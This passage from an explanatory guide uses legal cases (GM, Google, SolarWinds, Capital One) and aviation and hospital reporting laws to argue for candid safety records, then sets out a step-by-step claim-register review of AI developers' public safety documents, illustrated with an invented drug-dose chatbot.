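The Capital One ruling had much of the effect the bank predicted. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reports on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who handle data breaches. None of the 23 lawyers always wanted a written report at the end of an investigation, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". One lawyer said they got written reports in about 75% of cases before the ruling and at most 25% since.

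Lawyers also shaped the reports that investigators did write. One asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want a report to call a particular server vulnerable. Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If investigators suggest nine improvements and the company makes three, a plaintiff can blame the next breach on its failure to make the other six.

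Investigators thought that relying on spoken advice instead of written reports made companies less secure. Spoken advice is easily lost when employees leave, and an IT manager can't show it to executives when asking for money. Some advice is too long to give aloud, such as a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block or allow. Lawyers were also more willing to request a report when the company had handled a breach well, so the worst-handled breaches tended to have the least documentation. Many lawyers replied that talking to the client was enough, though several disagreed.

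These interviews can't show how common each practice is or prove that fear of lawsuits caused it. Some interviewees suspected that law firms specialising in breaches exaggerate how much privilege matters because privilege keeps them in charge of the work. But lawyers had little reason to invent a practice that makes them look bad, and the investigators described it too.

The alternatives Trenga suggested also seem to have been less practical than they sounded. Investigators complained that a newly hired firm has to learn the client's network during an emergency. The vast majority of the lawyers said companies don't commonly run two investigations, one for legal advice and one for security.

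Interviewees were less worried about security assessments that companies commission before a breach. Most thought the benefits of finding weaknesses far outweighed the legal risk, and that the danger of companies avoiding these assessments was mostly theoretical. For AI developers, this suggests that fear of lawsuits is a bigger threat to incident investigations than to tests before release. But it can still affect the tests. Some lawyers toned down security assessments before clients saw them, and one told a security firm to leave a terrible assessment in draft.

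### General Motors' list of words to avoid

In January 2008 General Motors (GM) gave some of its engineers a presentation on how to write about faults. One slide listed dozens of "judgment words" to avoid. Some were lurid, such as "rolling sarcophagus" and "Kevorkianesque", but the list also included "safety", "dangerous", "defect", "problem", "always" and "never". Another slide suggested replacing "problem" with "issue, condition, matter" and "defect" with "does not perform to design".

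Parts of the presentation were sensible. Engineers learned to replace "failed" with a measurement such as "visible crack 25mm long", and to make sure someone dealt with each risk they identified. But GM also listed "Dangerous... almost caused accident" among comments that "do not help identify and solve problems". A near-accident is a fact, and probably the one a safety investigator would most want to know.

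The slides became public because of a faulty ignition switch. It could slip out of position while someone was driving, which cut the engine's power and kept the airbags from inflating. GM didn't start recalling the cars until February 2014. The recall covered about 2.2 million vehicles in the United States, and Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) links the switches to 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

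Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), an agreement with the US road safety regulator, GM admitted that it had not reported the defect within the five working days required by law, and paid the maximum penalty of $35 million. It also agreed to train employees in proper documentation and to "expressly disavow" the kind of advice in the slides. Most of the order lasted three years, but this duty is permanent. Friedman, the regulator's acting head, said in *GM Consent Order Press Conference* (2014) that the slides discouraged words that engineers need when they warn their superiors about a suspected problem. GM responded that it now encouraged employees to discuss safety, according to Fox Business' *GM to engineers*.

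The list of words can't have caused the original failure. The inquiry that GM commissioned from the lawyer Anton Valukas, quoted in Jennings (2016), found that engineers had overlooked the danger in 2004 and 2005 because they didn't know the switch could disable the airbags. By 2012 a GM engineer was describing the danger plainly in an email, despite the slides. Friedman claimed only that the training "could have compounded" GM's other problems.

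Valukas also found that a number of GM employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. His team couldn't find a lawyer who had said this or a document that did. Employees had passed the supposed instruction to one another for years. Many committees had no clear record of who attended or what they decided. A company can therefore end up with poor records without anyone ordering it, and its lawyers may need to tell staff explicitly to take notes.

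### Google's deleted chats

Google trained its employees to "Communicate with Care". The training included ordinary advice, such as not writing when angry or tired. It also covered ways to make emails look privileged, including copying in lawyers and adding labels, according to Sidley's *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation*. Google's internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless an employee chose to keep them.

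When several antitrust lawsuits began, Google let employees decide which chats to save. Three federal judges criticised this, but only one penalised the company.

In the case over Google's app store, *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* (2023), Judge James Donato held a hearing with witnesses and ruled on whether the company had preserved its chats properly. He found that employees had taken the training "to heart" and had worried in their messages about what litigants might see (eDiscovery Today, *Google Sanctioned for Google Chat Spoliation*, 2023). He also found that Google had intended to keep evidence from its opponents. When Epic Games' part of the case went to trial, Donato told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have been unfavourable to Google. They ruled for Epic in December 2023, though nobody knows how much the instruction influenced them.

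In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in online search. Google had kept deleting chats after 24 hours even after the government told it to preserve evidence, and changed the setting only when the government asked for sanctions, according to Taft's *Court Rules Google Violated Antitrust Laws*. Mehta didn't sanction Google for the deletions because he had enough evidence without the chats and thought Google's intent didn't affect the result. But JD Supra's *Antitrust Sanctions* quotes his warning that any company that relies on employees to identify and save evidence "does so at its own peril". Judge Leonie Brinkema reached a similar conclusion about Google's advertising business in April 2025. She wrote that its deletions and misuse of privilege "may well be sanctionable" but that sanctions weren't needed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally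 Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*.

Google lost on important claims in all three cases, but it might have lost more with the deleted chats in evidence. Deleting them also hurt the company. According to Edelman, in *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, Donato ordered Google to produce more than 52,000 additional chats, and Texas and other states raised the deletions again in a separate lawsuit. A company that deletes chats also can't use them to defend itself.

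### A web page and the messages behind it

A company that keeps candid records may regret it if its public statements don't match them. In 2020 the software company SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in one of its products, which thousands of customers had installed. The SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, relying heavily on a "Security Statement" on the company's website that described strong passwords and strict limits on who could use its systems.

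The SEC compared this page with internal messages. In 2018 an engineer had warned that SolarWinds' remote access setup was "not very secure". In 2020 an employee wrote that the company was "so far from being a security minded company". Another told a customer that the company hadn't seen an attack like the customer's before, then messaged a colleague, "well I just lied".

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed the fraud claims over the Security Statement to continue, mainly because of what it said about passwords and access. He dismissed most of the other claims, including those about the risk factors in SolarWinds' annual reports and its first announcement of the attack. He also dismissed the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts, because their praise for the company's security was too general to mislead investors. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the remaining claims.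 SolarWinds paid no penalty, and no court decided whether the Security Statement was fraudulent.

Under this ruling, SolarWinds' vague boasts were legally safer than its detailed page, which is awkward for anyone who recommends specific writing. But the detail was a problem only because it was allegedly false. A company that says nothing definite about its security also gives customers no reason to trust it, and SolarWinds presumably published the page because customers kept asking.

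Security professionals told the court that the lawsuit would discourage their peers from discussing weaknesses frankly. The fear is reasonable because the SEC quoted employees who were only doing their jobs. But SolarWinds could have avoided the mismatch by correcting the web page, which it could do only if someone was willing to write down what was wrong.

None of these courts or regulators penalised a company just for failing to write something down. In general, US law punishes companies for destroying evidence but doesn't require them to create it. A company that tells investigators not to write a report will usually go unpunished, so the courts can't solve this problem alone.

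### Laws that protect candid reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake there. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over receiving the reports in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA can't use them to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of it another way. NASA has received around two million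 reports.

The clearest evidence that such protection increases reporting comes from Denmark. In 2001 it adopted a law that protected air traffic controllers and pilots from punishment for mistakes they reported, and kept their reports confidential. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so protection wasn't the only cause. The increase doesn't prove that flying became safer, although investigators can't fix hazards they don't know about.

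After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and publishes its view of the probable cause. US law prevents anyone from using the Board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Under the NTSB's rules, claimants can still use its investigators' factual reports and question the investigators about the facts, but not about their opinions. Families who sue have to pay their own experts to establish the cause. They also have less access to the investigation than the companies they are suing, because the NTSB invites manufacturers and airlines to help but excludes claimants' representatives.

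It is hard to tell whether investigators need this protection. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the English Court of Appeal allowed a dead passenger's family to use a British air accident report in their lawsuit, despite warnings that this would discourage witnesses. Britain's investigators still publish detailed reports, though some witnesses may have become more cautious.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gave hospitals a similar protection. If a hospital sends its analysis of a mistake to a specialist safety organisation, the analysis is privileged, but patients can still get their medical records. In 2019 the US health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with one of these organisations. Of those hospitals, 80% said the feedback had helped prevent further harm. But this was the hospitals' own opinion, and many were unsure exactly what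 the law protected.

This protection hurts patients when the hospital's analysis contains the best explanation of what went wrong. Florida's voters had given patients a right to records of medical mistakes in 2004, and a hospital argued that the federal law overrode that right. Florida's Supreme Court disagreed in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), ruling that hospitals couldn't hide records by putting them in the protected system if state law required hospitals to keep them.

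Candour doesn't always lead to more lawsuits. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about mistakes and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new lawsuits then fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month for every 100,000 patient visits. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may account for only part of the drop.

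| Report | Protection | What claimants can still use | Cost to claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to NASA | NASA removes names, and the FAA can't use the reports for punishment | Evidence from any accident investigation | They can't easily link an earlier warning to a person or flight |
| NTSB accident reports | Inadmissible in lawsuits for damages | Investigators' factual reports and factual testimony | They must pay experts to prove the cause |
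| Hospitals' safety analyses | Privileged | Medical records and, in some states, incident records | They may never see the hospital's explanation |
| AI incident reports in California | Exempt from public records requests | The developer's internal records, through discovery | They may not learn that an incident happened |

The protection for AI incident reports is the narrowest in the table. It makes the reports harder for journalists to get but creates no privilege, so a plaintiff who learns of an incident can ask the developer for its records. As a result, outsiders learn less, and engineers get little reassurance that their records will stay out of lawsuits. Schwarcz and colleagues make a similar criticism of two federal laws that encourage companies to share cybersecurity information with the government but do little to stop plaintiffs from obtaining it.

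Schwarcz and colleagues propose a trade for cybersecurity. A company's investigation after a breach would be privileged whether or not a lawyer ran it, and sharing the results with insurers or regulators wouldn't end the privilege. In return, the company would have to disclose specific evidence. In the most ambitious version, software or an independent company would automatically collect server logs and other records for plaintiffs, so the company couldn't choose what to keep. The privilege wouldn't cover assessments made before a breach, because the interviews gave little reason to think they needed it.

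AI is well suited to this arrangement, because a developer's systems can log what a model did without anyone writing an account of it. But the privilege would need a limit that aviation's rules don't have to spell out. Suppose the drug-dose chatbot harms someone in March, and a privileged investigation concludes that long conversations caused the error. If the developer doesn't fix the fault and the chatbot harms someone else in June, the March investigation is the best evidence that the developer knew. A fair law might keep the investigation out of the first victim's lawsuit but let the second victim use it. Engineers could then investigate freely, as long as the company acted on what they found.

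### Rules for candid records

No such law exists yet, so developers have to encourage candour while plaintiffs can still read most of what staff write. They should start by separating facts from opinions, without banning either. GM was right that "visible crack 25mm long" is more useful than "failed". But it was wrong to treat "dangerous" as bad writing, because an engineer's opinion that something is dangerous may be the most important part of the record. The engineer should label it as an opinion and give the evidence for it.

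Every concern should also end with a decision and a reason, even if the decision is to do nothing. At GM, proposed solutions to the switch problem repeatedly died in committees. NHTSA also prohibited the company from delaying a meeting about a possible recall because it hadn't yet found the cause or a remedy. For an AI developer, this means that a concern can't stay open just because nobody can explain the model's behaviour. Here is how the drug-dose developer might record one:

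| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facts | On 11 May 2026, version 3 recommended more than the maximum dose in 24 of 300 difficult long conversations. In 19 of them, the first failure came after turn 60. |
| Opinion | Test engineer: "I think this is dangerous. We should stop answering questions about children's liquid medicines, which were involved in 15 of the failures." |
| Unknown | How often this happens with real users |
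| Decision | On 13 May the head of safety limited conversations to 50 turns, and rejected the engineer's proposal for now. |
| Reason | The limit should prevent most of these failures. Parents who get no answer may rely on worse sources. |
| Next check | Repeat the test by 1 June. If more than 3 of 300 conversations fail, block questions about children's liquid medicines. |

A plaintiff would quote "I think this is dangerous" and the rejection of the engineer's proposal. But the same page shows that the developer acted within two days and considered the alternative. If the reason for the rejection had been "a block would reduce revenue", the record would be very damaging, and someone in the meeting might have objected before anyone got hurt. The same format solves the problem of the nine recommendations, because the company can record why it didn't adopt six of them.

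Developers should decide how long to keep each type of record before any dispute begins. A company may lawfully delete casual chats after, for example, 90 days if it has no duty to keep them and applies the same schedule to everyone. It should keep test results, incident records and safety decisions much longer. Under the EU's new product liability rules, people can generally claim for ten years after a product goes on the market, and for up to 25 if an injury is slow to appear. When a lawsuit becomes likely, the legal department should switch off automatic deletion centrally. Google got into trouble for leaving that choice to employees. Staff should also copy any safety decision made in a chat into the permanent record on the same day.

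Legal advice belongs in a separate document. Engineers should investigate an incident and write their report in the ordinary way, assuming that an opponent may read it. If the company's lawyers need a confidential analysis, they can commission their own, with a separate contract, budget and list of recipients. A small developer may not be able to afford both for every incident. If it has to choose, it should keep the engineers' report, because a lawyer's memo won't help anyone repair the model.

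Managers can test whether these rules are working by comparing what staff report with what automatic monitoring finds. Suppose monitoring detects 40 incidents in a quarter that staff must have noticed, but staff report only 10 of them. The form might take too long, or staff might be afraid of lawyers, and the company should ask them which it is. A sudden fall in reports after a lawsuit or a training session would be a particularly bad sign if monitoring shows no fall in incidents.

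## Checking a document with a hostile reader before release

Candid records protect a company only if someone compares them with what the company publishes. The SEC compared SolarWinds' internal records with its public statements after a major hack. A developer can make the same comparison before release, while there is still time to change the document.

### What listed companies already do

Companies listed in the US have to run a similar check. Under the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), a company's chief executive and finance chief must certify that, as far as they know, each report contains no untrue or misleading statement about anything material. The company must also have disclosure controls, procedures for getting important information to the people who write and sign the reports. The SEC can punish a company for poor disclosure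 controls even if they never led to a flawed report.

The SEC also recommended a committee to decide what the company has to disclose, with members from accounting, law, risk, investor relations and the business units. In a survey of 135 companies for EY's *Harnessing disclosure committees for modern reporting* (2024), 96% had one. According to Daily Journal's *Disclosure committees a key component of good disclosure*, a committee helps executives show that they made a meaningful inquiry before signing.

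Only 3% of the disclosure committees regularly reviewed what the company put on its website, and 12% reviewed disclosures about generative AI and other new technology. Developers usually publish system cards and safety frameworks on their websites, so a listed AI developer could have a good disclosure committee that never sees them.

EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) found that 92% of 102 companies also asked staff to sign for the information they contributed. However, only 18% asked marketing staff to sign, and 44% kept the sign-offs separate from the disclosure committee's work. Many companies said the sign-offs had rarely or never raised a concern, which could mean that the reports were accurate or that people sign without looking. About two-thirds of companies sent everyone the same questions, which probably encourages careless signing.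 An AI developer should instead ask each person to confirm particular sentences.

### Who should run the review

The model team knows where the records are, but by this stage it usually believes the model is ready and may explain away evidence that it isn't, a problem Leveson warned about in safety cases. If the team reviews the document alone, it will tend to leave in claims that are too strong. Lawyers are better at spotting legally risky sentences, but some prefer a vague page to a useful one, like those who told breach investigators to leave out recommendations, so a review run only by lawyers will tend to remove facts that users need.

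A release editor from outside both groups should run the check, perhaps from internal audit or risk management. The editor needs the power to delay publication and should report to the executive who signs the document. The model team supplies records, lawyers give advice, and marketing staff attend because they will quote the document later. A small developer could use someone from another product or hire an outsider for a few days. Everyone should assume that an opponent may read the editor's notes.

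### Step 1: build the claim register

A claim register links every factual statement in a public document to the internal record that supports it. The editor starts by splitting the document into separate claims, including those in headings, charts and footnotes. "Outside experts test every model before release" contains at least three claims: that the experts come from outside, that they test every model, and that they finish before release.

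For each claim, the register lists the exact words, the supporting record, the record's date, the model version, and someone who could defend the claim under oath. It notes whether the claim is about a past event, a test result, a current practice or a promise. A test log can support a claim about a test result, but a promise must be backed by an approved rule and a person with the authority to keep it.

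The editor then goes through test results, incident reports, audit findings and open concerns to check whether the page should mention them, because a register built only from the page can't reveal an omission.

Research on scientific papers suggests that this second pass is worthwhile. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether 22 language models could find mismatches between papers and their accompanying code. The best models found only 46.7% of the real mismatches, and models had particular trouble with steps that appeared in the code but not in the paper.

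In *Dude*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had AI agents check papers against their code and the code against the papers. A single agent found 58.7% of the mismatches. Separate agents working in both directions found 75%, but about a quarter of their reports were false alarms. When Liu and colleagues also filtered out trivial differences and let the agents clarify vague claims with each other, the system found 80.4%, and about 94% of its reports were correct. The biggest improvement was in finding details missing from the paper. A developer comparing a document with internal records should expect similar false alarms, because most of those records contain nothing the public needs to know.

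### Step 2: trace each claim to a dated record

Someone who didn't write the page should open each cited record and confirm that it supports the exact claim. A writer can easily link to the right test report but the wrong version or table, and software often misses this kind of error. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether language models could tell if a cited page supported a legal claim. The models caught 93–100% of the errors when the citation led to the wrong case, but when it led to the wrong page of the right case, they caught only 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in lawyers' briefs. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed, it justified its answer with text that wasn't on the page.

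Stricter instructions raised the share of wrong-page errors that GPT-5 caught in court opinions from 56% to 69%, but also raised the share of good citations it rejected from 12% to 17%.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers. The best systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine learning papers, but at most 47% and 60%, respectively, of the errors about what a cited paper had said. One AI agent found 29% of the astrophysics errors when asked in one sentence for a referee's report, and 61% when given detailed instructions. Even then, it never opened the cited papers, which it could access. A developer should therefore make its software open every record and quote the relevant passage, and have a person check the quotation. A second model can remove some false alarms before that check,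 as in *To Err Is Human* (2025).

Newer models have surpassed the ones in these studies, so a developer should test its own software by planting errors in a copy of the page. Suppose the software finds 14 of 20 planted errors (70%) and also 7 real ones. If the real errors are about as easy to find as the planted ones, the page probably has about 10 real errors, of which about 3 are still undetected. The developer should test human reviewers the same way, because *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors.

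### Step 3: search for contradictions

The editor next compares the page with everything else the company has said on each subject, including earlier versions, advertisements, sales presentations, executives' interviews and posts, and anything sent to regulators or investors. The editor looks for conflicts like those raised by Sam Altman's post about GPT-5.3-Codex and by the two start dates in OpenAI's training data summaries.

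Searching by subject works better than searching by phrase, because a conflicting statement will probably use different words. To check "we monitor use continuously", the editor might also search for "oversight", "alerts" and "logging". When two statements conflict, the company should correct whichever is wrong, even if it is the older one. If both are right, a few words about the date or definition will usually explain the difference.

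### Step 4: read the page as three opponents

Three reviewers read the page as a plaintiff's lawyer, a reporter and an opposing expert. The lawyer looks for statements that are false or show that the company knew of a danger. The reporter wants to know who got hurt and what the company left out. The expert tries to recalculate the results. Each should read only the page, as a real opponent would, and write down questions before seeing the register or talking to the others.

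There is decent evidence that it helps to assign someone to argue against the prevailing view. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that in past research, groups with such a devil's advocate performed better than groups relying on unopposed expert advice. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a review that reached a similar conclusion about individuals' judgements. But *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people can struggle to argue for something they don't believe, so their objections may be superficial. The best reviewers already doubt the document, as a scientist who has criticised the company's tests might, and at least one should come from outside the company.

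An AI critic may help reviewers pool what they know. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person had some information that the others lacked, as an engineer, a lawyer and a marketer would in a release review. In some groups, an AI summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and played devil's advocate by arguing for other options. These groups agreed on the best candidate 57% of the time, compared with 33% for groups without the AI. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from playing devil's advocate.

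The developer should also test the page on people who have no reason to attack it. In interviews for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), every participant doubted that a non-expert analyst would understand a model card or know what to do with it. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested people on what explanations of machine learning models stated and what they left unspecified. People inferred too much about what was unspecified.

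A developer can copy this design by asking ten outsiders to mark statements about the page "true", "false" or "not stated on the page". If the page reports a test of single messages, one statement might be "The chatbot refuses 99.5% of harmful requests in long conversations." If six people mark it "true", the page is misleading, even though every sentence in it is accurate.

### Step 5: fix, narrow or delete each failing claim

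If a claim fails the check, the developer can change its practice to make the claim true, for example by repairing the monitoring before release. It can also narrow the claim to what the record supports, or delete it. Deleting a claim can remove the limitation on a nearby result, so the editor should reread the whole paragraph afterwards.

Suppose the developer of the invented drug-dose chatbot drafts this page for version 4 in October 2026:

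> Outside experts tested version 4 extensively. It refuses 99.5% of harmful requests. We used no pirated books in training. We monitor use continuously. We will stop the release if the model reaches our danger threshold. An independent firm audited our system.

The reviewers might ask these questions.

| Claim | Plaintiff's lawyer | Reporter | Opposing expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | What problems did the experts report, and which remain? | Who paid them? | Did they test the final version, and for how long? |
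| 99.5% refusals | Did you know it did worse in long conversations? | What did it say when it didn't refuse? | How many requests did you test? |
| No pirated books | Who looked for them, and where? | Does this include books that someone copied onto ordinary websites? | Did you filter the web pages? |
| Continuous monitoring | Was it working when my client used the chatbot? | Does anyone read the alerts at weekends? | Does it cover internal tests? |
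| Threshold | Has any version reached it, and what did you do? | Who decides? | Which test measures it? |
| Audit | What did the auditor find wrong? | Who chose the auditor? | Which version did it examine? |

The next table gives the records that would answer them and a sentence or two that those records support.

| Claim | Record | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Contracts, and the testers' report of 14 August 2026 | We paid six outside experts to test a near-final version for a total of 60 hours in August 2026. They reported 11 problems, and we have fixed 8. Nobody outside the company has tested the final version. |
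| 99.5% refusals | Test log of 2 September 2026 | Version 4 refused 398 of 400 harmful requests that we sent as single messages. It gave harmful help in 9 of 100 longer conversations. |
| No pirated books | List of training files, and notes of a search on 3 September 2026 | We searched our training files and found no collections of pirated books. The files include web pages from Common Crawl. We did not filter these for pirated text and don't know how much they contain. |
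| Continuous monitoring | The software's activity log and the staff rota | Software scans users' conversations, and staff review its alerts on weekdays. It was off on 8 August 2026 and does not cover our internal tests. |
| Threshold | Safety decision of 13 May 2026, extended to later versions in July, and the latest test results | If more than 3 of 300 long conversations fail our dose test, the head of safety must block questions about children's liquid medicines. Version 4 failed in 2. We have no rule that requires us to stop a release. |
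| Audit | Audit report from April 2026, and the repair log | An auditor we chose and paid examined version 3. It found that our software had missed 6 of 200 answers, although we had said it checked every dose. We have repaired the software. No auditor has examined version 4. |

The new page is several times as long, but it answers most of the reviewers' 18 questions. It still omits what the chatbot said when it failed to refuse, though the developer may have good reason to withhold details that would help someone misuse the chatbot.

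The claim about pirated books shows why negative claims are hard to support. No record can prove that something is absent from millions of files, so the developer can only report where it looked and what it didn't check. The sentence about the threshold was worse, because in it the developer promised something it had never decided to do. The developer could adopt a real rule for stopping a release, but should do so before publishing the promise.

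### Step 6: log what remains unresolved

Some problems will remain on release day. For each one, the log should name the person who accepted it, who should have the authority to delay the release, and record any disagreement. For example:

> This issue is open as of 2 October 2026 because nobody outside the company has tested the final version. The head of product accepted this because the changes since August affected only the layout of answers. The test lead disagreed and thought the changes could affect refusals. The outside experts will repeat their tests by 31 October.

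The log makes the head of product think about the decision before taking responsibility for it. It also includes a date for checking who was right. Only 54% of the disclosure committees in EY's survey kept formal minutes, and the others may have trouble showing what they considered.

### Step 7: plan corrections

The developer should decide before release who will handle reports of errors and how quickly. It might promise to answer within two working days and to correct any important error within five. The correction should appear at the top of the page with its date and the old wording.

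The register makes corrections easier. If someone discovers in November that the test of long conversations missed some failures, the editor can use it to find every page, sales presentation and regulatory filing that cites 9 in 100. The editor should also recheck the affected entries whenever the model, a test or the monitoring changes.

### Signs of a poor review

- The page became longer but answers no more of the reviewers' questions.
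- The reviewers changed many words but no claims.
- Phrases such as "extensive testing" replaced numbers that looked bad.
- Most of the supporting records date from the week of release, which suggests that staff wrote them to fit the page.
- The same person wrote the claim, supplied the record and approved both.
- The limitations are all in an appendix, and outside readers still misunderstand the main result.
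- The log is empty, or the same executive accepts the same problem at every release.
- The reviewers received the page the day before publication, when nobody was willing to delay it.
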